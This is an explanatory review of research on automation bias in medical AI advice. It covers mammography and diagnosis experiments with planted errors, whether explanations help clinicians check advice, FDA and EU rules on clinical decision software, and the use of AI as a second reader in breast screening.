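Radiologists reading mammograms start with much more skill, but many of them still followed wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers prepared a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

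| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. This suggests that professional expertise does not reliably protect users from wrong advice.

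*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that the figures of around 80% are for accuracy with correct advice. The falls from those figures therefore combine the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice, so they don't measure the harm compared with working alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

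How much experience seems to help depends heavily on the error rate. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, the very experienced radiologists would average about 71% and the inexperienced about 62%. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists reacted as they did in the experiment, the averages would be about 80% and 77%. Most of the gap disappears because there are few errors for the experienced radiologists to catch.

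Very experienced readers did better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, with and without AI marks on the images. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the mark and only 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, so the percentages are imprecise, but unlike the mammography experiment, this study also measured how readers did without AI.

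The form of the advice may explain the difference. A mark on an artery shows the reader where to look, and an expert can inspect that spot and recognise a normal variation. A BI-RADS rating applies to the whole image, so checking it means reading the mammogram again. Sánchez draws a similar contrast between flags and full diagnoses.

An AI's marks can make users more likely to overlook what it fails to mark. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers were professionals doing their usual kind of work, but they had no mark to inspect where the AI had missed a cancer.

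### How many of the mistakes came from the advice?

Matching a wrong suggestion doesn't prove that someone followed it, because people and machines make some of the same mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, though some of those residents might have given the same answer alone. A better method compares how often people make a particular mistake with and without the wrong advice.

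*Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) compared how internal medicine residents interpreted electrocardiograms with and without a computer's reading. Seeing the computer's reading made the residents more accurate overall. But when it was wrong, they agreed with it about two-thirds of the time if they could see it and about one-third of the time if they could not, so roughly half of the agreement would have happened anyway.

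*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) made the same comparison with an LLM assistant. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only about half. The assistant made enough errors of its own on these difficult cases that the researchers didn't plant any. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see it (57%) and 19 of the 47 where they couldn't (40%).

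If those rates are right, the visible suggestion misled about 28% of the doctors who would otherwise have avoided that mistake. This is much less alarming than 57%. The difference was not statistically significant, though, and the data fit anything from a slight benefit to an increase of 37 points. The assistant also helped overall: doctors listed the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. The quarter of doctors who were weakest alone gained about 35 points, and the strongest quarter gained nothing measurable. Part of that contrast may be luck, because the researchers ranked the doctors by the same unaided scores that they then used as the baseline. (The authors' affiliations also include the company that makes the assistant.)

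Experiments with planted errors may make people look better at detecting errors than they would be with a real system. Berger and colleagues found that an AI's own errors tend to fall on cases that people also find hard, which fits the high rate of matching when the suggestion was hidden. In those cases, a user often doesn't know the correct answer. A planted error can fall on an easy case, where a competent user would know the answer.

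Even so, planted LLM errors misled physicians in a randomized trial reported by Sánchez. The 44 physicians worked through six written cases with an LLM's suggestions available. For half of them, the suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which evidently did not protect them fully. A physician can know that LLMs make mistakes and still not know which statement about a patient is wrong. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

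In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. General distrust of AI would not help much if physicians are as easily misled by a colleague.

### Who gained from help with rare diseases

Rare diseases are a good place to look for the paradox because most doctors see only a few cases in a career. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels from recent trainees to consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with ten suggestions from an OpenAI model, and then with the model's reasoning as well.

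The recent trainees and the specialists in other fields improved significantly, but the haematologists, who had started well ahead, did not. After seeing the suggestions, the four groups no longer differed significantly. Adding the reasoning brought no significant further gain, so the benefit came mainly from the list of names.

This fits half of the paradox, that people with less knowledge gain more from good advice. The study provides weaker evidence for the other half. Yu, Chen and colleagues report that physicians were far less likely to improve when the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list, and they conclude that such lists mislead. But their analysis combined physicians who got worse with those who stayed the same, so a consultant who was right from the start and ignored a bad list counted as failing to improve. Physicians also rated the bad lists as less useful, but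 they did so after the researchers had shown them the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone spotted the problem in time.

### Experts who expected errors

Most of these experiments infer whether people noticed an error from their final answers. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured this more directly by asking people how far they agreed with each piece of advice. Twelve raters scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong and were told to verify its scores rather than copy them.

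These conditions were favourable for catching errors, because the raters had already formed their own opinions and the researchers kept only planted errors that a person could identify from the video. Even so, the raters disagreed with only 44% of the 26 errors, and they also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, noticing 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

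The raters detected 44% of the wrong scores and mistakenly rejected 10% of the correct ones. That gives them about 1.1 on Berger and colleagues' index of discrimination, compared with 3.5 for the imaginary expert who caught 95% of errors. The raters were only 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct score as a wrong one. They could tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to be the only safeguard.

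Noticing an error also had little effect on what the raters did next. They revised 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. This stubbornness was useful when the AI was wrong, because they usually kept their original judgments, but it also meant that they often ignored the AI when it was right.

The raters were experts only in a loose sense. All had a degree and some teaching experience, but the videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters, who were novices on this topic, had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

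### Which expertise helps

Together, the experiments suggest that expertise helps people reject wrong advice but is rarely enough, and that it depends heavily on the task. A professional title is a poor guide to whether someone has the relevant expertise. An experienced cardiologist who doesn't know the rule about cryptococcal meningitis could accept the HIV recommendation as readily as the nurse.

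Experts who know enough to spot an error still have to apply that knowledge. They seem to do so more reliably when the advice points to something they can inspect, as with the marks on brain scans, or when they have already formed an opinion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), likewise reports that people defer more as the advice becomes harder to verify. That would explain how very experienced radiologists could rate mammograms well and still go along with so many wrong ratings.

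A hospital that relies on its staff to catch a program's mistakes therefore needs to measure how often they catch the kinds of mistakes the program makes. Mixing about a hundred known errors into a training exercise would be enough to estimate the detection rate to within ten percentage points. The hospital should also measure how often staff reject correct advice, because someone who rejects all advice would catch every error.

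## Do explanations let users check the advice, as regulators assume?

MYCIN's users could inspect its reasoning with two commands, WHY and HOW. If they typed WHY instead of answering a question, the program displayed, in English, the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established, and the condition that the answer would settle. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion, and so on up to the choice of drug. HOW listed the rules that had led to a conclusion.

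Suppose a nurse asks why such a program has ruled out tetracycline for a six-year-old, and it displays the rule "if the patient is under eight, do not give tetracycline". The nurse can confirm the child's age and see that the program applied the rule correctly. But judging the rule requires knowing the reason for it, which isn't on the screen: tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently. A nurse who doesn't know that the rule mainly protects teeth can't tell when to break it, for example when the infection could kill and stained teeth may be an acceptable risk. Doctors do give a drug from the tetracycline family to young children with Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a dangerous tick-borne infection.

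William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, discussed the tetracycline rule in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). He had tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the rules left out the reasons behind them. The people who wrote the rules knew those reasons, but the program could reach its conclusions without them. Some rules also contained conditions with no medical meaning. One rule about bacterial meningitis applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a student could easily have mistaken it for a fact about bacteria.

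MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands accurately described what the system had done, but experts could get much more out of these explanations than novices could, because experts could recall the reasons the explanations left out.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says that a maze has a way through, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and has to solve the maze only if the path is wrong.

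Even a very poor adviser can be useful when its advice is this easy to check. In another of their examples, an AI picks the right label for only 10% of images, but its explanations let anyone recognise a right label immediately. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with this AI, and a person who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%.

Most explanations in the research literature show which features influenced the AI, such as the words it weighted most heavily in a film review, rather than whether its answer is right. If the AI calls a review positive because of "wowed" and "engaging", a reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether the writer liked the film. The same kind of highlighting works well for factual questions. If a user asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, the user can check the answer by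 reading that phrase.

Fok and Weld collected 29 published results, on tasks from predicting reoffending to solving mazes, and looked for cases where people with an AI outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. In five of the 29, the explanations let people verify the AI's answers, and the combination outperformed both in all five. It did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three the same was true when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence figures. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public, so knowing the outcomes could have influenced them. Their test also misses some benefits, because a novice who learns to follow a good program gains a lot without outperforming it.

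Their argument fits the formula for joint accuracy, under which a user with advice can be more accurate than either the user or the advice alone only if the user rejects wrong advice more often than right advice.

Even in the maze, a path can only confirm that a solution exists, since a faulty path doesn't prove that there is none. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI says which is nearest the start and draws a path to it. The path proves that the exit can be reached, but a person would need the shortest paths to all three exits to check that it is the nearest.

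Medical recommendations are often like the maze with three exits. A program that tells the nurse to start HIV drugs today could cite a real guideline that recommends prompt treatment for most patients. The nurse could find the passage and confirm that the program had reported it correctly. But the nurse needs to know about the exception for cryptococcal meningitis, and an explanation of why the program chose its answer would not normally mention an exception that the program had missed.

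Fok and Weld accept that verifying an answer takes knowledge of the task. Someone checking a path through a maze, for example, has to know that it can't cross walls. They borrow a condition from research on group problem-solving, which is that members who can't find the answer must still know enough to recognise it when a colleague presents it. An explanation can reduce the knowledge needed, but checking the answers to many medical questions still takes a good deal.

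### What explanations did for clinicians

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that the right kind of explanation solves the problem. In this experiment, 101 American radiologists received 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats, with any mistakes left in.

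| What the radiologists saw | How often the LLM was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points | How often they gave the LLM's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. For the ranked list, the column counts only the first choice.)

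Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain, which was also significantly larger than the gain from a bare diagnosis. But as the last column shows, radiologists gave the LLM's wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they saw almost none. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors. Each rate comes from only four or five wrong diagnoses, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of one.

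The improvement must have come largely from other sources, probably including better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to write out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the LLM was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. But it still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for the LLM's correctness. Reasoning may have made radiologists readier to accept correct diagnoses, which would fit both that result and the table.

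In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested more directly whether explanations help users detect bad advice. They asked 457 hospital clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the regions of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

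Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps therefore reduced the loss by about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The biased models' heat maps often highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which was a warning sign. Fok and Weld expected that an explanation might sometimes expose such a fatal flaw. But a clinician has to notice that the highlighted region is irrelevant and conclude that the prediction is worthless, and even then the heat map doesn't help them find the right diagnosis.

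The two studies look contradictory mainly because they report different things. Spitzer and colleagues' main result is an average over all 20 cases, and the LLM was right in most of them. Jabbour and colleagues separated good advice from bad. In both studies, clinicians who saw an explanation were somewhat more accurate when the advice was good, but neither study found clear evidence that explanations protected them from bad advice. The explanations also differed in format. Step-by-step reasoning includes claims about the patient that a radiologist can compare with the scan, whereas a heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the model. It is discouraging that the reasoning apparently didn't expose more errors, since it gave radiologists more to check. Written explanations can even make matters worse for people with less knowledge, as they did for the lay people judging moles.

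### "Competent human intervention"

American regulators have relied on people's ability to check medical software since the 1980s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats disease. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) traces the agency's policy to a 1987 draft that exempted makers of several kinds of software from notifying it before sale, including programs that gave an opportunity for "competent human intervention". A 1989 draft repeated the policy, which the FDA followed for almost 20 years.

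The wording quoted in *Genetic database software as medical devices* required that a person could intervene "before any impact on human health occurs", using clinical judgment and experience to check the output. This sensibly separates a program that advises a doctor from one that controls a drug pump, but it treats having a chance to intervene as much the same as knowing when to. The nurse in the rural clinic is competent and can reject the HIV recommendation, but may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

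Another possible safeguard is testing software before release. *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), by the law firm Mintz, describes an FDA study of recalls between 1983 and 1991. The study traced over 90% of software-related device failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before routine production. This suggests that such testing could have prevented many of the failures, though the recalls involved regulated devices and so don't show how the exempt programs performed.

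When FDA reopened the question in 1996, a group of medical computing, library and nursing organisations proposed keeping most clinical software exempt. Miller and Gardner (1997) set out the proposal in *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems*. Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, and Gardner argued that FDA had too little money and staff to regulate everything and should concentrate on high-risk systems that left little room for competent human intervention. For the rest, they recommended local oversight and a code of good business practices for developers. With local oversight, a hospital can have a specialist examine a program before any nurse uses it.

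The FDA eventually gave up on a general software policy because the number and variety of products had grown too fast. In December 2016, after software companies had pressed for clarity, Congress created an exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software that makes recommendations to health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a device if its maker intends it to let them "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

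Evans and Ossorio (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures* that, because the test is what a company "intends", the software doesn't have to succeed in explaining anything. FDA usually has to accept a company's stated intent, even if physicians misuse the product and the company knows it. But FDA need not believe a stated intention that nobody could carry out. The agency could therefore challenge a program so opaque that its intended users would be unlikely to understand it. To do so, it would need some way to measure what those users understand.

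FDA's first draft guidance on the exemption, in 2017, set a much stricter test. *Genetic database software as medical devices* reports that users had to be able to reach the recommendation themselves, without relying mainly on the software. This test would make the advice checkable, but only by limiting the exemption to users who could have managed without the software, which would include the specialist but not the nurse.

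### The 2026 guidance

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives FDA's current, nonbinding interpretation of the Act's four criteria, all of which a program must meet to be exempt. FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The agency's commissioner presented it as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, found no fundamental deregulatory shift.

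| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Uses a single potassium result from the record | Interprets a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings |
| 2. Works with medical information | Uses symptoms, diagnoses and published guidelines | Uses genetic data with no established relevance |
| 3. Supports a health professional's decision | Ranks treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Gives a specific directive, or advises patients |
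| 4. Lets the professional review the basis | Names the guideline and shows how the patient matches it | Raises an alarm for a possible stroke |

A program that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, and FDA can require devices to go through review before sale. Software that reads mammograms or skin images fails a criterion however well it explains its output, so it is already a device.

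The third criterion favours lists of options over single answers, on the theory that a list leaves the decision to the professional. Spitzer and colleagues' results raise doubts about that theory. Radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses gave the LLM's first choice most of the time when it was wrong, much more often than those who saw just one diagnosis. The list put the right answer first in 65% of cases and somewhere among the five in 80%, so the right answer was sometimes there for them to choose. (The formats were wrong on different cases, and the list's mistakes may have been more tempting.)

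A single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, which sounds like a simpler version of MYCIN. But the user often needs to check whether only one option is appropriate for the particular patient. A program that wrongly told the nurse to start HIV drugs today would also present that as the one appropriate option.

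Urgent advice fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its basis. In its guidance, FDA cites automation bias, which it expects to get worse under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can qualify for FDA's leniency, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours generally can't. MYCIN's advice on acute meningitis would probably have failed too. This part of the policy makes good sense because even experts detect few errors without time to look, though having time helps only people who know what to look for.

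To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the program uses, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and point out missing information. In one of the guidance's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram report fails the criterion, although its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, because it doesn't fully disclose its inputs, how independent its test data were, or which variables mattered most for the patient. In another, a program that ranks cancer drugs passes, partly because it supplies the full reports of the studies behind its ranking.

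In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March town hall, an FDA official said that software using an LLM may also meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables professionals to review the basis of its recommendations.

Software for patients and their carers can't qualify for the exemption, because the Act covers only recommendations to health professionals. A program that tells a person with diabetes how much insulin to take is a device even if it shows every step of the calculation. FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules against some low-risk products for patients under its other policies. Congress came close to recognising the paradox when it withheld the exemption from software for the people least able to check the advice, but it drew the line by professional licence. The guidance defines a health professional as anyone licensed,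 registered or certified to provide care, including practical nurses, dentists and social workers. FDA expects the intended user to have enough training to understand the basis for a recommendation, but the developer decides who the intended user is.

### Europe's requirement to stay aware

European law has no exemption for software whose reasoning a professional can see. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that EU device rules put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a moderate risk class by default, and in a higher class if its errors could cause serious harm. AI in those classes generally also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight.

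Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which included medical devices under the original Act.

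Awareness of automation bias is worth having, but even a 20-hour course on AI did not fully protect physicians from planted LLM errors. Awareness would also do little for the nurse, whose problem isn't automation bias. Article 14 has a more concrete requirement in one area, remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

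The EU and American rules share a weakness. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that European device law uses software's intended purpose to determine whether it informs a decision or drives it, but its actual influence depends on how people behave. A company may intend its program only to inform nurses, yet the nurses may follow it every time.

### Seeing the basis and judging it

The HIV program could plausibly qualify for the American exemption, or at least for the FDA's decision not to enforce the rules. It works from diagnoses in the patient's record, advises a licensed professional, cites a published guideline and leaves time to read it. Yet the nurse can see the whole basis for the recommendation and still not realize that it is wrong.

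FDA could fairly reply that the exemption never guaranteed that every user would catch every error. A textbook can mislead a nurse in the same way, and nobody expects the agency to approve textbooks. Its resources are limited, so it concentrates on software that people are least able to check, including the systems it has approved to act without a clinician. Publishing the basis of a program's advice also helps even if the nurse can't judge it, because a hospital pharmacist or a professional society could read the guideline once, find the exception and warn every clinic that uses the program.

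This is a good argument for making companies disclose the basis of their software's advice. FDA recommends disclosing, among other things, how accurate the program was in tests and on what kinds of patients, which is what a user who can't judge individual recommendations most needs. It is a weaker argument for the exemption, because the program can go on sale without a regulator confirming those figures, and pharmacists don't have to read them. Evans and Ossorio warn that if something goes wrong, the physician who relied on the software will generally be liable.

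The exemption would be easier to defend if companies had to show that their intended users can actually review the advice. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing for this, but the FDA official said at the town hall that the agency had no specific recommendations on what kind. Evans and Ossorio suggest asking a panel of doctors whether a program's output makes sense to them. That would catch explanations nobody can follow, but it could miss wrong advice that makes sense. A better test would plant errors in the advice, as a hospital can do with its own staff, and show it to rural nurses with the full explanations. If the nurses reject right and wrong recommendations equally often, the explanations haven't enabled them to review the advice, and the company should have to prove that the program is accurate enough to follow without review.

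## Does a system do better as a second reader?

A program can wait until the user has decided before commenting, instead of giving a recommendation and explaining it. A second reader is a person or system that examines a case in addition to a first reader, who judges it independently. In the rural clinic, the nurse would write down a plan, and the program would compare it with its own and comment only if the two differed. The program's advice can't sway the nurse's judgment before the nurse has seen it, and a disagreement gives the nurse a sign, missing in the HIV case, that there is something to look up.

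Using the program as a second reader also reduces the number of cases that need review. If the nurse and the program agree about nine patients in ten, only the tenth needs another look. But if both make the same mistake, they agree and nobody reviews the case. For example, a nurse might plan to start a patient on HIV drugs today because most new patients should have them. A program that applies the same general rule would agree, even for a patient who is an exception.

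### What a second reader adds, in numbers

Suppose two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers on mammograms, and a clinic calls a woman back whenever either of them sees something suspicious. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of the cancers the first missed, so together they miss 4%.

Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, though. Suppose both radiologists always miss the faintest 10% of cancers, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but together they miss about 11%. If they missed exactly the same cancers, the pair would miss 20%, and the second radiologist would find nothing new.

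False alarms also add up. Say the clinic screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and each radiologist raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy women. If all their errors are independent, the results depend on what the clinic does when they disagree:

| Arrangement | Cancers found, of 60 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 48 | 497 |
| Two readers, and either can call a woman back | 58 | 969 |
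| Two readers, and a skilled third settles disagreements | 56 | 214 |
| Two readers, and a coin toss settles disagreements | 48 | 497 |

When either reader can call a woman back, adding the second reader finds about ten more cancers but causes about 470 more false alarms. The skilled third reader in the table upholds 90% of the disputed cancers and 20% of the disputed false alarms, which is much better than one reader on both cancers found and false alarms. But the first two readers disagree about roughly 960 women, so at three minutes each the third reader needs 48 hours.

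Settling disagreements between two readers by coin toss does no better than using a single reader, because it gives the average of their separate results. This is true even if the readers share errors. A second reader therefore helps only if someone can tell, better than chance, which reader is right when they disagree.

That can be difficult even for professionals. Berger and colleagues' data suggest that when one person is right and the AI is wrong, a second person is often wrong too, so a colleague's blind vote would often reject the correct answer. A colleague who hears both sides may do better.

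### Programs that commented on the physician's plan

ATTENDING, which Perry Miller built in the early 1980s to comment on anaesthesia plans, was the first medical program called a critiquing system. (This is not the Miller who worked on INTERNIST-1.) According to *Critiquing*, Gertner's (1994) review of such programs, ATTENDING worked through a network of the choices an anaesthetist has to make and looked up what the patient's medical problems implied for each one. It then produced a prose commentary on the plan's risks, possible alternatives and the choices it found acceptable.

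Anaesthesia suited this approach because it often has no single right answer. If a patient with asthma has just eaten, for example, quickly inserting a breathing tube lowers the risk that the patient will inhale food, but it can also set off an asthma attack. Two good anaesthetists might weigh those risks differently, so Perry Miller put the discussion of risks and trade-offs at the centre of the method in *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983). Another 1983 paper, *ATTENDING*, contrasts the program with systems that "in effect attempt to tell a physician what to do". Gertner explains that some physicians might take such a system's answer too literally, while others might get tired of disagreeing with it and stop using the system.

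ONCOCIN, the Stanford chemotherapy program, at first proposed treatment itself. Physicians could overrule it but had to justify themselves every time, and they disliked this so much that the developers reversed the order. In the new version, the physician entered a plan first. The program still generated its own plan, compared the two step by step, and listed the significant differences. The physician could ask for the rule behind any difference.

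The change solved a problem of acceptance, because physicians no longer had to defend every departure from the program's plan and could ignore the program when there was nothing to discuss. But they still had to judge whether an objection was right. Gertner, who was building a critiquing system for gunshot and stab wounds, describes the relationship as one between "two experts or near-experts". Even experts could benefit. When specialists reviewed 97 trauma cases, they rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 and the plans of the underlying program, TraumAID, unacceptable in four.

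A later system, Hypercritic, also spared physicians the typing that had burdened users of MYCIN. It read the electronic records of patients with high blood pressure and commented on their treatment. Its developer compared its comments with those of eight physicians who reviewed the same records. Hypercritic's comments largely agreed with the physicians' opinions, but it made fewer comments and missed several kinds of problem altogether. A physician could therefore take its comments seriously but could not assume the treatment was sound when it made none.

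### The long test in mammography

Few fields have tested computer second readers for as long, or on as many patients, as breast screening. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program in 1998. A radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram alone, then turn on the program's marks and look again at those places. Most American clinics had only one radiologist read each mammogram, so the program looked like a cheap substitute for the second radiologist that many European countries use.

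Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 American centres from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software during that time. At those seven, callbacks rose from 101 to 132 per 1,000 mammograms, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Some of the extra callbacks may have occurred because the radiologists were new to the software.

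Inexperience is less likely to explain the later results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined more than 600,000 mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without the software. They caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the software. The study was not a randomized trial, so other differences between clinics may explain part of this gap. But the result is consistent with the eye-tracking study in which readers overlooked cancers that the AI hadn't marked. The radiologists may have been less thorough in their first reading because they knew the software would then mark the images.

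A British trial had meanwhile found that the same kind of software could work well. Gilbert and colleagues (2008), in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, had the mammograms of about 28,000 women read both by two people and by one person with the software. Two people found 199 of the 227 cancers, and one person with the software found 198. But the software caused more false alarms. One person using it called back 3.9% of the women, while two people called back 3.4%.

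These results are hard to reconcile. If one reader with the software is as good as two, the software should have helped American radiologists who read alone. The British readers were in a trial with a fixed procedure, and they called back far fewer women to begin with. Perhaps they did the first reading properly and dismissed false marks more confidently, while in ordinary American clinics nobody checked whether radiologists looked at the images before switching on the marks.

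The number of false marks was a serious problem in any case. Suppose a program puts two false marks on each woman's images, which was typical at the time, and a radiologist working alone misses one cancer per 1,000 women. The radiologist then has to dismiss 2,000 false marks for each missed cancer the program could catch. A radiologist who does that all day will learn to dismiss marks quickly, including the correct ones.

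### The new generation

Newer programs learned from large collections of mammograms with known outcomes, whereas older ones mostly searched for features their programmers had specified. The newer programs also score each examination as a whole, so a clinic can choose the score at which the program alerts someone.

In the German study PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), radiologists used such a score for second reading in the strict sense. Two radiologists read each woman's images, as usual in Germany. If a radiologist using the AI judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The AI also labelled more than half of the examinations as normal in advance.

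The study covered 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without, and called back about the same share of women either way. The alert appeared in 3,959 examinations, 1.5% of those in the AI group. In 204 of them, a radiologist accepted the alert and the woman was found to have cancer. That is about one cancer for every 19 alerts, compared with one for every 2,000 false marks in the example above. The other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway. PRAIM was also not randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and the researchers could only adjust for differences between the groups.

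The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious findings and scored each examination from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the examination, two for a score of 10 and one for any lower score. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises the trial's earlier results as a 44% reduction in reading work and 29% more cancers found.

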